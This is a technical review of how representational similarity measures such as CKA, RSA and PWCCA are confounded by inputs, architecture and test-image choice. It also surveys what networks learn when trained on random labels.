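Trained networks tend to match in their large components. Kornblith and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights and multiplied each principal direction of one network's similarity table by the other network's table. If a direction has the same strength in both networks, both tables stretch it by the same amount without turning it. In the example, B's table stretches $u$ ninefold, as A's does, but sends $v$ to zero. The two CIFAR-10 networks shared mainly the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and those directions spanned far fewer dimensions than the layer had.

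But a strong shared direction isn't necessarily a nuisance like brightness. These two networks had learned the same task, so some of their shared directions may have come from the labels. Kornblith and colleagues point out that distances between activations, which depend mostly on the large components, are useful in practice, for example in style transfer (redrawing one image in the style of another). To tell whether a shared direction comes from the inputs or from training, we need a comparison that lacks one of the two.

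### Untrained networks as a baseline

Two networks with random weights have learned nothing, so any similarity between them beyond chance comes from the inputs and the architecture. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured neighbour overlap between untrained vision models. Pairs with the same architecture but different random weights overlapped by 0.72 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.83. Pairs from different architecture families averaged about 0.54. The difference of about 0.29 comes from sharing an architecture, and the remaining 0.54 must come from the inputs and whatever the families have in common.

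Untrained models can score higher than trained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The mean CKA was 0.864 between randomly initialized models and 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap with $k=5$ was also higher between the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity between language models is architectural rather than learned.

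Some of the 0.864 may be chance, because it is an ordinary CKA score. For a layer of 3,000 neurons with white activations, ordinary CKA gives a chance score of 0.79 on 800 inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which compared language models before and after pretraining, reports that debiasing largely removed the high CKA between unrelated random representations.

Chance cannot explain the neighbour overlap, because it would give a score of only $5/799\approx0.006$. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, and separating the problems only by benchmark would raise the expected overlap to just $5/199\approx0.025$. Untrained language models therefore agree on much finer distinctions. This is probably because they still blend the words of a prompt together, so prompts with many words in common get similar activations in all of them.

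*To Align or Not To Align* also compared pretrained models with untrained ones and found almost no neighbour overlap, for both vision and language models. If two trained networks were alike because both passed on the layout of the raw inputs, each should also resemble an untrained network that does the same. Training seems to replace most of the original neighbours, so the trained models need not have inherited their similarity from the similarity between untrained ones, and subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would be a mistake. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is more informative. A single strong direction such as brightness could still survive training without affecting this comparison much, because knowing that a photograph is bright hardly narrows down which ten of a thousand others are closest to it.

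Usama and Chang have other evidence that the trained models are more alike in how they handle the inputs than in how they reason. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. These scores also come from ordinary CKA, on only about 200 problems in each difficulty group, so the differences between the scores are more trustworthy than their absolute values.

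*The Platonic Defense* (2026), by contrast, reports that trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more aligned than randomly initialized ones, and attributes the alignment to learning rather than architecture. CKA, one of its two measures, cannot exceed 1, so the untrained encoders must have scored about 0.03 or less. Across these studies, untrained CKA ranges from about 0.03 or less to 0.864. The inputs, layers, architectures and version of CKA could all contribute to that range, so an untrained baseline from one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

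### Which measures separate model families

A measure's sensitivity to architecture and training can be tested on networks that all receive the same inputs. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, did this with 35 vision models, all pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture (convolutional networks, transformers and two hybrid designs) and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they compared the scores of pairs within a family with those of pairs from different families:

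$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}} .$$

A $d'$ of 2 means that the two averages are two typical standard deviations apart.

| Measure | How it matches the two representations | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | compares tables, fits nothing | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | compares tables, fits nothing | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | pairs up neurons | 3.59 |
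| Procrustes | rotates or reflects | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | predicts one from the other by linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | finds correlated directions, weighted | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | drops low-variance components, then finds correlated directions | 1.02 |

The more freedom a measure has to transform one representation into the other, the worse it separates the families. Shared inputs raise the scores of all pairs, but RSA and CKA evidently still separate the families.

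Members of a family share an architecture, so a high $d'$ does not show that a measure detects learned content. The untrained vision models above were more alike within an architecture (0.83) than across families (0.54), so a measure could separate some of these families before training. Better evidence comes from families that differ only in how they were trained. Wu and colleagues report that RSA, CKA and soft matching reliably separated supervised from self-supervised models of the same architecture, particularly among convolutional networks.

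Training also mattered more than architecture when they combined all seven measures into one score using similarity network fusion. Self-supervised convolutional networks then grouped with self-supervised transformers rather than with supervised convolutional networks. The combined score had a $d'$ of 12.42. Some of that increase probably comes from the fusion method itself, which repeatedly blends each model's similarities with those of its nearest neighbours and so makes existing groups tighter.

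A low $d'$ may also reflect a real similarity between families. Wu and colleagues suggest that the information a linear readout can extract may be more consistent across families than the geometry is. If so, linear predictivity and the CCA measures separate the families poorly because the families share that information.

### Test images that make different features look alike

Networks that learned different features can also score high because of the choice of test images. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a case using one pixel in each image.

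Researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to every image, at a position that depended only on the image's class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network, with a rank correlation above 0.9. A second network trained on these images learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified images perfectly with the pixel but was near chance without it. The pixel made no difference to the ordinary network.

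On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The researchers also trained networks with pixel positions that did not match the class distances. Their RSA scores were much lower, although these networks also relied on one pixel.

Two results count against the objection that the networks represent the images alike in the compared layer and only the classifier on top uses different information. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the score would not depend on the pixel's position if this were true. The stronger evidence, also from their results, is that the same two networks scored low on images without the pixel.

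The same method worked with brain data. For recordings from macaque visual cortex, they used a 5-by-5-pixel patch and placed it to match the distances between eight object categories in the recordings. A network that relied on the patch matched the cortex as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the original images. For human brain data, they placed the pixels without using the recordings. They followed an obvious hierarchy, with animate categories near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. This was enough to match the score of a network trained on natural images, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

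The human result makes the problem more plausible outside the laboratory. Cats and dogs are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses texture and one that uses shape could arrange the categories similarly. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such confounds explain any published score. The later abstract *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that the confounds likely exist in the datasets researchers use. Both recommend experiments that deliberately change the images so that the competing features no longer vary together.

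An untrained baseline would not reveal this problem, because the networks had to learn to use the pixel. Some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that there is a problem, since they hold that a representation consists only of the similarities between its states. On that view, the two networks really did represent the images similarly when the pixel was present. But they represented the images differently when it was absent, so even on this view the score holds only for the images tested.

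### Symmetric inputs can lower scores

Shared inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

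Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ changes the similarity table but loses no information, because a linear readout turned by the same amount recovers the input perfectly. For two inputs 90° apart, the dot product of the activations is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is 0 when $\varphi=0$ and $\tfrac12$ when $\varphi=45°$. On four inputs spaced 90° apart, linear CKA between the codes at these two angles is $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$. Shuffling the inputs gives the same score, because all four inputs are equally dissimilar in the code at $\varphi=0$. A score calibrated against shuffled inputs would therefore be zero, even though the two codes carry the same information.

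Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this. If the set of inputs has a symmetry (here, turning the circle) and the task respects it, two codes that differ only by that symmetry can support the task equally well. Their similarity tables agree for all inputs only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection, and it often doesn't when neurons respond nonlinearly. They found the same effect in networks trained to encode images.

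Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect, and a larger set could give a different score. The equivalence also fails if some directions matter to the task, as they do when telling a 6 from a 9.

### Regressing out the inputs

Cui and colleagues try to remove the contribution of the inputs from the score directly. Let $K$ be a network's table of similarities between inputs, and let $K^0$ be the same table for the raw inputs, such as pixel values. They fit $K$ as a multiple of $K^0$ by least squares and keep the remainder:

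$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products cannot, so they set those to zero before computing CKA. They call the result deconfounded CKA. If the photographs of cats and dogs differed only in brightness at the level of pixels, $K^0$ would be a multiple of $uu^\top$. The regression would leave $vv^\top$ for network A and $ww^\top$ for network B, and their score would fall from 0.99 to 0.

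The correction reversed the misleading ranking from the start of this report. The score for the two noise-filled networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and the score for the pretrained network and its further-trained copy fell from 0.95 to 0.72. Chance may account for some of the remaining 0.43, since there were only 20 images and the regression does not correct for chance.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared one ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by permuting the ImageNet network's weights or adding heavy noise to them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, with ordinary CKA, none of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than the noise-based pairs, and 28% scored clearly higher than the permuted pairs. With deconfounded CKA, all 50 scored clearly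 higher than both. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either version of CKA. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes.

They also trained copies of a multilingual language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. Copies trained on languages less similar to English should end up less similar to the original model. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for deconfounded CKA, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only four languages. On corrupted images, the correction raised CKA's average rank correlation with differences in accuracy only from 0.139 to 0.145.

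The method can also fail to remove the confound, because it fits only one coefficient to the whole table. Suppose the pixels carry all three properties of the photographs, with $K^0=9uu^\top+vv^\top+ww^\top$. Then $\hat\alpha=82/83$ for both networks, and the remainder for network A is

$$dK_A=\tfrac{1}{83}\left(9uu^\top+vv^\top-82\,ww^\top\right).$$

Setting the negative eigenvalue to zero leaves a scaled-down copy of A's original table. The same happens to B, so deconfounded CKA is 81/82 again. This case is artificial, but pixels in real images can carry several properties at different strengths.

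Regression also requires the analyst to know what to remove. In the single-pixel experiment, the pixel is a tiny part of each image, so it would barely affect the pixel table. Dujmović and colleagues warn that regression may not be enough when the confound is unknown and present throughout the dataset, and say they know of no statistical method that fully solves this problem.

Regression can also remove too much. Suppose A and B had both learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones. Their strong response to brightness would be a shared learned feature, but the regression would still remove it. A network's table can resemble the pixel table because the network passes the pixels on or because training strengthened something already visible in them, and the regression removes the resemblance in both cases. This probably affects edge and colour detectors in early layers.

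Cui and colleagues met a version of this problem when they regressed out the previous layer's table instead of the pixel table. This helped them recognize trained pairs in deeper blocks, but they note that it discards information from all earlier layers and eventually the similarity in what the networks do. They leave the problem open. Some learned similarity does survive the regression in their results, since the trained pair kept a score of 0.72 and the correction made trained pairs easier to recognize in early layers, but these results don't show how much the regression removes.

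The label randomization test avoids this trade-off, because the analyst does not need to estimate what the inputs contribute.

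## What networks learn from random labels

The label randomization test assumes that random labels change what a network learns. Similarity scores cannot test this assumption, because the test exists to check those scores. Training experiments provide other evidence, such as how a network's weights change as it memorizes random labels and how quickly it then learns a second task.

### Fitting random labels

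In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. Each image kept its random label throughout training, and the images, architectures and training settings stayed the same. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

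| Network | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, but on new images they did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the class of functions these networks can learn is not simple, so the simplicity of that class cannot explain why the networks generalize. We cannot tell from the accuracies what happens in the inner layers.

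Not every network fits random labels easily. AlexNet failed to fit them when trained with weight decay. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained a network with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. It fitted only 34.2% of the labels when it started from random weights, but 93.9% when it started from GPT-2's pretrained weights. Experimenters therefore need to check that a network trained on random labels has memorized them.

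### How memorizing networks differ from generalizing ones

Networks that memorize the same labels can still behave differently on new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks with different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images after training. On new images, they became more confident during training but disagreed more with one another, and their predictions for an image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either the training images or new ones.

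Networks that memorize random labels make different predictions on new images, so a low similarity score between two of them could be correct. This complicates the label randomization test, which assumes these networks should be alike. Their inner layers may still be similar, however, because a small change near the output can be enough to change a prediction.

The inner weights also differ between memorizing and generalizing networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on true labels with ones trained on random labels. The inner weight matrices had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. A low-rank matrix passes on only a few directions of its input, which may be enough for ten real classes but not for thousands of unrelated labels.

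Information about individual images becomes easier to read in later layers. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a single-layer classifier to predict random labels from a network's activations. The classifier got almost no labels right from the first layer's activations but reached high accuracy from later layers. It also failed when the network still had its random starting weights, so training must have made this information readable.

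### First-layer weights and principal components

A network's first layer can learn from the images even when the labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the first layer's weights align on average with the principal components of the inputs. Let $w$ be the weights of a randomly chosen first-layer neuron after training, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal components, with variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \dots$ that all differ. Alignment means that the $v_i$ are also the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w=\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$.

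The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights with no preferred direction. It uses a symmetry, which is easiest to see by flipping the sign of one component.

1. Flip every input along $v_i$ and leave the other components alone. The flipped data are as likely as the original data, and the random labels fit them equally well because they have no connection to the inputs.
2. Flip the starting weights in the same way. They are also as likely as before.
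3. The first layer uses its inputs only through dot products $w\cdot x$, and flipping both vectors leaves the dot product unchanged. Training therefore goes exactly as before, except that the final first-layer weights are flipped.
4. The trained weights $w$ and their flipped version are therefore equally likely. Flipping changes the sign of $(w\cdot v_i)(w\cdot v_j)$ for $j\neq i$, so its average must be zero:

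$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot v_i)(w\cdot v_j)\big]=0 .$$

This makes the $v_i$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$. With true labels, the first step fails, because flipping a component of a cat photograph may not give another photograph of a cat. Maennel and colleagues nevertheless found alignment in convolutional networks trained on true labels. They attribute this to each first-layer neuron receiving only a small patch of the image, since a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains very little information about the label.

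Alignment alone does not show that a network has learned anything, since the theorem also holds before training. The starting weights vary equally in all directions, so any set of perpendicular directions will do as eigenvectors. What training changes is the amount of variation along each component,

$$\tau_i^2=v_i^\top\Sigma_w v_i .$$

The $\tau_i$ start out equal. After training, $\tau_i$ tends to rise with $\sigma_i$ and then fall for the largest components. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that weights grow faster along high-variance components, but that training limits the strongest ones when they would otherwise dominate the rest. On CIFAR-10, the curve had a similar shape for true and random labels.

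### When random-label training helps or hurts

A network can learn things from random labels that help it with a second task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other images. In some settings it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. Training on random labels also makes the weights larger, which can by itself speed up later learning, so Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage. The network still had an advantage.

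Much of the advantage came from the covariance of the weights. In a small network with one convolutional layer, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and recovered almost all the advantage. They also built starting weights for three convolutional layers from the principal components of each layer's inputs, without training on any labels. After 100 steps of training on true labels, test accuracy was 40% with these weights and 31% with ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% and 53%.

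Changing the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes made random-label training slow later learning in the same VGG16 experiment. Many neurons in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding to most images when the second task began, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. Slower learning was rare across the paper's experiments, but final test accuracy on true labels was lower both in the VGG16 example that learned faster and in the one that learned slower.

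Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the head start in epochs, or passes through the training images. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch on one set of random labels saved about one epoch on another. This roughly held even when the second set used different images. The benefit disappeared when they drew new labels for the same images after every epoch, so it depended on each image keeping its label.

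They also found a head start that the statistics of photographs cannot explain, so Maennel and colleagues' account is incomplete. Training on images made of independent random pixels helped a network memorize labels for photographs later, and for some training lengths it saved more epochs than it took. A weaker benefit remained even when they drew new random-pixel images after every epoch, although the network never predicted the labels of those images better than chance. Independent pixels vary equally in every direction, so no principal component stands out for the first layer to learn. Yet the head start from the convolutional layers depended partly on the covariance of their weights. Resetting the covariance removed the head start, and keeping only the covariance preserved some of it. The last layer also provided a head start, but only because its weights had grown, by a factor of 24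 with random labels and 14 with random pixels.

Attri and Guth's measurements may help explain the head start from random pixels. They found that the number of epochs a network needs to fit 95% of $n$ training images is close to

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}.$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives the total number of image presentations, $an+b$. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels, while $a$ was about 10, 35 and 29 respectively. One interpretation is that networks go through a start-up phase of similar length whatever they learn, and that earlier training completes part of it. Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism. If this interpretation is right, some of the similarity that training produces is unrelated to the images.

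### Are the true classes still there?

A memorizing network can keep information about the true classes that its output doesn't use. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on fully random labels, then used the true labels to build a simple classifier on each layer. For each class, the classifier finds the directions that account for most of the layer's activity on that class, then assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit it best. It correctly classified 95% of new handwritten digits and 69% of new clothing images, although the networks' own outputs were at chance. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified only 4%, where guessing gives 1%.

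These figures show that memorization did not erase the classes, but not that it made them easier to find, since digits are already easy to classify from raw pixels. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a single hidden layer on randomly labeled handwritten digits and compared them with untrained ones. A classifier built on the hidden layer of a network trained on random labels was less accurate than one built on an untrained layer, though the gap shrank when the networks had more parameters per training image.

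Luo and Shen found the opposite for the GPT-2 architecture. Training it from random weights on randomly labelled images raised the accuracy of a later linear classifier by 11.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 on CIFAR-100. Depth may explain the difference. With one hidden layer, the neurons that receive the pixels also have to help fit the random labels, whereas in a deeper network later layers can do much of that fitting. Luo and Shen's network had also fitted only a third of the random CIFAR-10 labels, so it may have specialized less.

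### Partly random labels and language models

Label randomization tests often include networks trained on partly random labels. These networks can learn the true pattern and memorize the exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses simple learners whose training labels mostly follow a rule, with the rest set by coin flips. A learner with enough spare capacity can recover the rule and memorize the random labels, but the settings that are best for one are often worse for the other. In experiments on CIFAR-10, representations learned by deeper networks greatly reduced this conflict.

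The length of training also matters. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies wide networks trained on data with a real pattern and noisy labels. Its approximate theory predicts that a network learns the useful features early, begins to fit the noise much later, after a time that grows with its width, and has lost the features by the end of training. Two networks trained on the same partly random labels could therefore differ because one trained for longer.

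In language models, memorization can build directly on a learned rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) taught small models to add four-digit numbers from examples in which 5% of the answers were wrong. The models memorized the wrong answers but still computed the right ones in earlier layers. For the mislabelled sums, a middle layer gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, the models answered questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. Removing the mentor's identity from the activations made the models worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, even though a model could have memorized those answers without it. These results suggest that networks trained on a few wrong labels share real features with those trained on none, but they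 do not extend to fully random labels, which contain no rule to learn.

Training on random text differs from training on random labels because a language model's target is the next piece of the text itself. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that already expects ordinary language can still learn from random strings that the text is random, though the study treated them as leaving nothing general to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained a small set of added weights on random sequences, each containing 704 bits of information. With the original model's predictions, encoding a new random sequence took 1,068 bits on average. After training on the largest dataset, it took about 840 bits because the added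 weights had learned the overall statistics of random text, although by the study's measure they had not memorized any training sequence.

### When a high score is correct

Random labels break the link between an image and its label, but the network still has to tell the images apart to give each one its own label. A generalizing network also has to encode the images, and both may come to favour the same input directions. For the first layer, this has a direct effect on CKA. Let the rows of $Z$ be the inputs, with the mean subtracted, and suppose the layer has $d$ neurons with weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$. Before the nonlinearity, its table of similarities between inputs is

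$$Z\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k w_k^\top\Big)Z^\top\approx d\,Z\Sigma_w Z^\top$$

when the layer is wide. If two networks have the same $\Sigma_w$, even up to a constant factor, their CKA is close to 1 whatever labels they learned. In an untrained layer, $\Sigma_w$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the table is roughly that of the raw inputs. Training on either kind of label changes $\Sigma_w$, and Maennel and colleagues' curves suggest that it does so in a similar way.

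The resulting similarity in these earlier layers is shared learning, so a high score for them is correct. But the raw inputs can also raise the score, so a comparison with untrained layers is still necessary. There is more reason to expect a difference in later layers, where memorizing networks are more specialized.

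## Layer-by-layer comparisons of networks trained on true and random labels

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) to compare networks that had memorized random labels with networks that had learned the true ones. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with the same architecture of eleven convolutional layers but different starting weights. Five networks learned the true labels. The other five memorized labels that had been shuffled once, so each image had the same arbitrary label in all five networks' training data. Both groups reached a training loss near zero.

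At each layer, they averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image, then computed, on the training images, the PWCCA distance (one minus the PWCCA score) between each pair of networks. With five networks in each group, there were ten pairs of generalizing networks, ten pairs of memorizing networks and 25 mixed pairs.

In the early layers, pairs of networks were equally close whether both generalized, both memorized, or one did each. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much closer to one another than the memorizing networks were, although the distance between generalizing networks was still well above zero. The memorizing networks were no closer to one another than to the generalizing networks, even though they had all learned the same labels.

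Morcos and colleagues concluded that each memorizing network fit the labels in its own way. This may be right, but PWCCA could also have missed something they shared. A linear readout of each network's last hidden layer gives the same label for the same training image, so these layers must have some directions in common. Ten labels account for at most nine such directions, in a layer with 512 filters, and averaging over positions may have removed some of them. Ding and colleagues found with BERT that different starting weights also have a large effect on PWCCA, and every pair in this experiment had different starting weights. However, PWCCA still detected a similarity between generalizing networks, so starting weights alone cannot explain the result.

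A separate experiment suggests that training on true labels makes networks more similar. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of networks of different widths and compared their final layers of filters. The average CCA distance fell from about 0.47 for narrow networks to 0.28 for wide ones, whereas before training the narrow and wide networks differed less, at about 0.67 and 0.63. Distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, but width could explain much of this, since wider networks were both more alike and more accurate.

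### Other measures on the same networks

Plain CCA and SVCCA, which drops low-variance components first, showed the same broad pattern, but both gave larger distances than PWCCA in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues call these distances overestimates, which assumes that PWCCA is more accurate. Plain CCA also did not show that the generalizing networks became more alike in the last two layers.

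Cosine and Euclidean distance showed no difference between the groups. These distances compare networks neuron by neuron, which does not work when the networks started from different weights. Someone using only cosine distance would have concluded that the labels did not affect how similar the networks became.

### Training images and test images

On training images, Morcos and colleagues found nearly identical outputs among the memorizing networks and also among the generalizing networks. On test images, only the generalizing networks still had similar outputs.

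The networks agree on training images because networks that have memorized the same labels must give nearly the same outputs, however different their inner layers are. Attri and Guth found the same contrast in the predictions of their 20 memorizing networks. Their networks also disagreed more for a while during training, even on the training images, before they converged on the labels. A comparison of outputs on training images can therefore also depend on when training stopped.

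### Change from the starting weights

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, used CKA to measure how far each layer of a network had moved from its random starting point. The network had four convolutional blocks with 64 filters each, and they repeated every run with five seeds.

They wanted labels with intermediate degrees of randomness, so they numbered the $D$ classes from 0 to $D-1$ and replaced each true label $y$ with

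$$y_d=(y+Y)\bmod D,$$

where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$, with each value equally likely. With $d=0$ the labels are true, and with $d=D-1$ they are completely random. On CIFAR-10 with $d=1$, about half of the cats keep their label and the rest get the next label on the list, "deer".

When the classes are equally common, the true class provides $\log_2\frac{D}{d+1}$ bits of information about the new label. For ten classes, that is 3.3 bits at $d=0$, 1 bit at $d=4$ and 0 bits at $d=9$. Once $d$ reaches 1, the true label is tied with at least one other as the most common label for its class. Replacing a fixed share of the labels with random ones would instead keep the true label the most common for each class until almost all the labels were random.

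Early layers changed less than later ones, even with true labels. As the labels became more random, all the layers changed less, especially the early ones. With only a few randomly labelled images, almost all the change was in the last layer, but larger training sets also changed earlier layers. Goerttler and Obermayer concluded that memorization happens mainly in the last layer when possible.

These scores measure change from initialization, which only weakly constrains how similar two trained networks are to each other. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. If two networks start from the same weights and each ends up with a CKA of 0.9 to that starting point, their CKA with each other could be anywhere from $2(0.9)^2-1=0.62$ to 1. If each has a CKA of 0.5 to the starting point, the range is 0 to 1. Networks with different starting weights could be even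 less similar. Goerttler and Obermayer's results are therefore compatible with early layers being similar across true and random labels, but don't demonstrate that they are.

### Random labels after pretraining

Pretraining reversed the effect of random labels. Goerttler and Obermayer pretrained networks on the CIFAR-10 training set with true labels, then trained them further on 5,000 of the test images. The more random the new labels were, the more the layers changed. They found the same reversal when the second dataset was SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

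Another condition shifted every label by the same amount, so that all the cats got one wrong label and all the dogs got another. The network had to learn new names for the classes, but could still use what it had already learned about them. Its early layers changed more than with the original labels but much less than with random ones, so new labels alone did not explain the change seen with random labels.

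After training on completely random labels, the network's representations were closer to those of its original random weights than to those of the pretrained network. Goerttler and Obermayer say that the network unlearned structure that didn't help it memorize the labels. The network may instead have moved towards the layout of the raw inputs, which any random network partly preserves. A comparison with a fresh set of random weights could help decide between these explanations.

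Resemblance to the starting weights can also increase without random labels. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, even with the original CIFAR-10 labels, the first layer ended up closer to its random starting point than to its state when the network generalized best. This did not happen with stochastic gradient descent, which Goerttler and Obermayer used with momentum, or in vision transformers. The transformer's layers also tended to change at the same time, so the contrast between early and late layers may be weaker outside convolutional networks.

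### Later comparisons between networks

CKA also gives high early-layer scores, but it does so even when one network is untrained. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels and one that kept its initial random weights. In the early layers, the network trained on true labels had a relatively high CKA with both of the others, whether or not the networks shared a seed.

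Davari and colleagues argue that these scores are misleading because the filters in the first two layers looked very different in the three networks. Linear classifiers trained on those layers also differed in how accurately they recognized new images. The classifiers are better evidence than the filters' appearance, since two sets of filters can look different and still produce representations that are rotations of each other. The difference in accuracy shows that class information was easier to read from some networks than from others, despite the high CKA.

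To compare early layers, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the first layers of one network to the remaining layers of another with a simple trainable layer, and measured how much accuracy the combined network lost. The first half of a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10% or 50% random labels worked as well as the corresponding layers of a network trained on true labels, but the first half of a network trained with 100% random labels did not.

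Stitching tests whether one network can use another's features, not whether their representations have the same geometry. A high PWCCA or CKA score is therefore compatible with a loss of accuracy when the early layers come from a network trained on completely random labels. The loss suggests that these layers lack something the task needs, or represent it in a form that the simple joining layer cannot convert.

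Comparisons within a single network also show the effect of random labels in the later layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) examined how a deep convolutional network arranged training images that had wrong labels. The early layers grouped these images by their true classes, and only later layers grouped them by their assigned labels. The network was also trained on correctly labelled images, so it had a real pattern to learn.

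A nearest-neighbour test gave similar results. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment that classified each image by the true labels of its nearest neighbours in a given layer. In networks fitted to random labels, accuracy dropped sharply in the deep layers. Accuracy on this test differs from neighbour overlap between two networks, which could be low even if both layers grouped images by class, because an image's nearest neighbours within its class might differ between the layers.

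### Edge detectors or input structure

Morcos and colleagues suggest that their networks had similar early layers because they had all learned edge detectors and other basic features, which a network probably needs whatever its labels are. Early layers may instead resemble one another because they stay close to the input. Davari and colleagues' untrained network supports this explanation, since it had learned nothing and still scored high. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiment, however, the early layers of trained networks were much less similar to those of untrained networks than to those of other trained networks.

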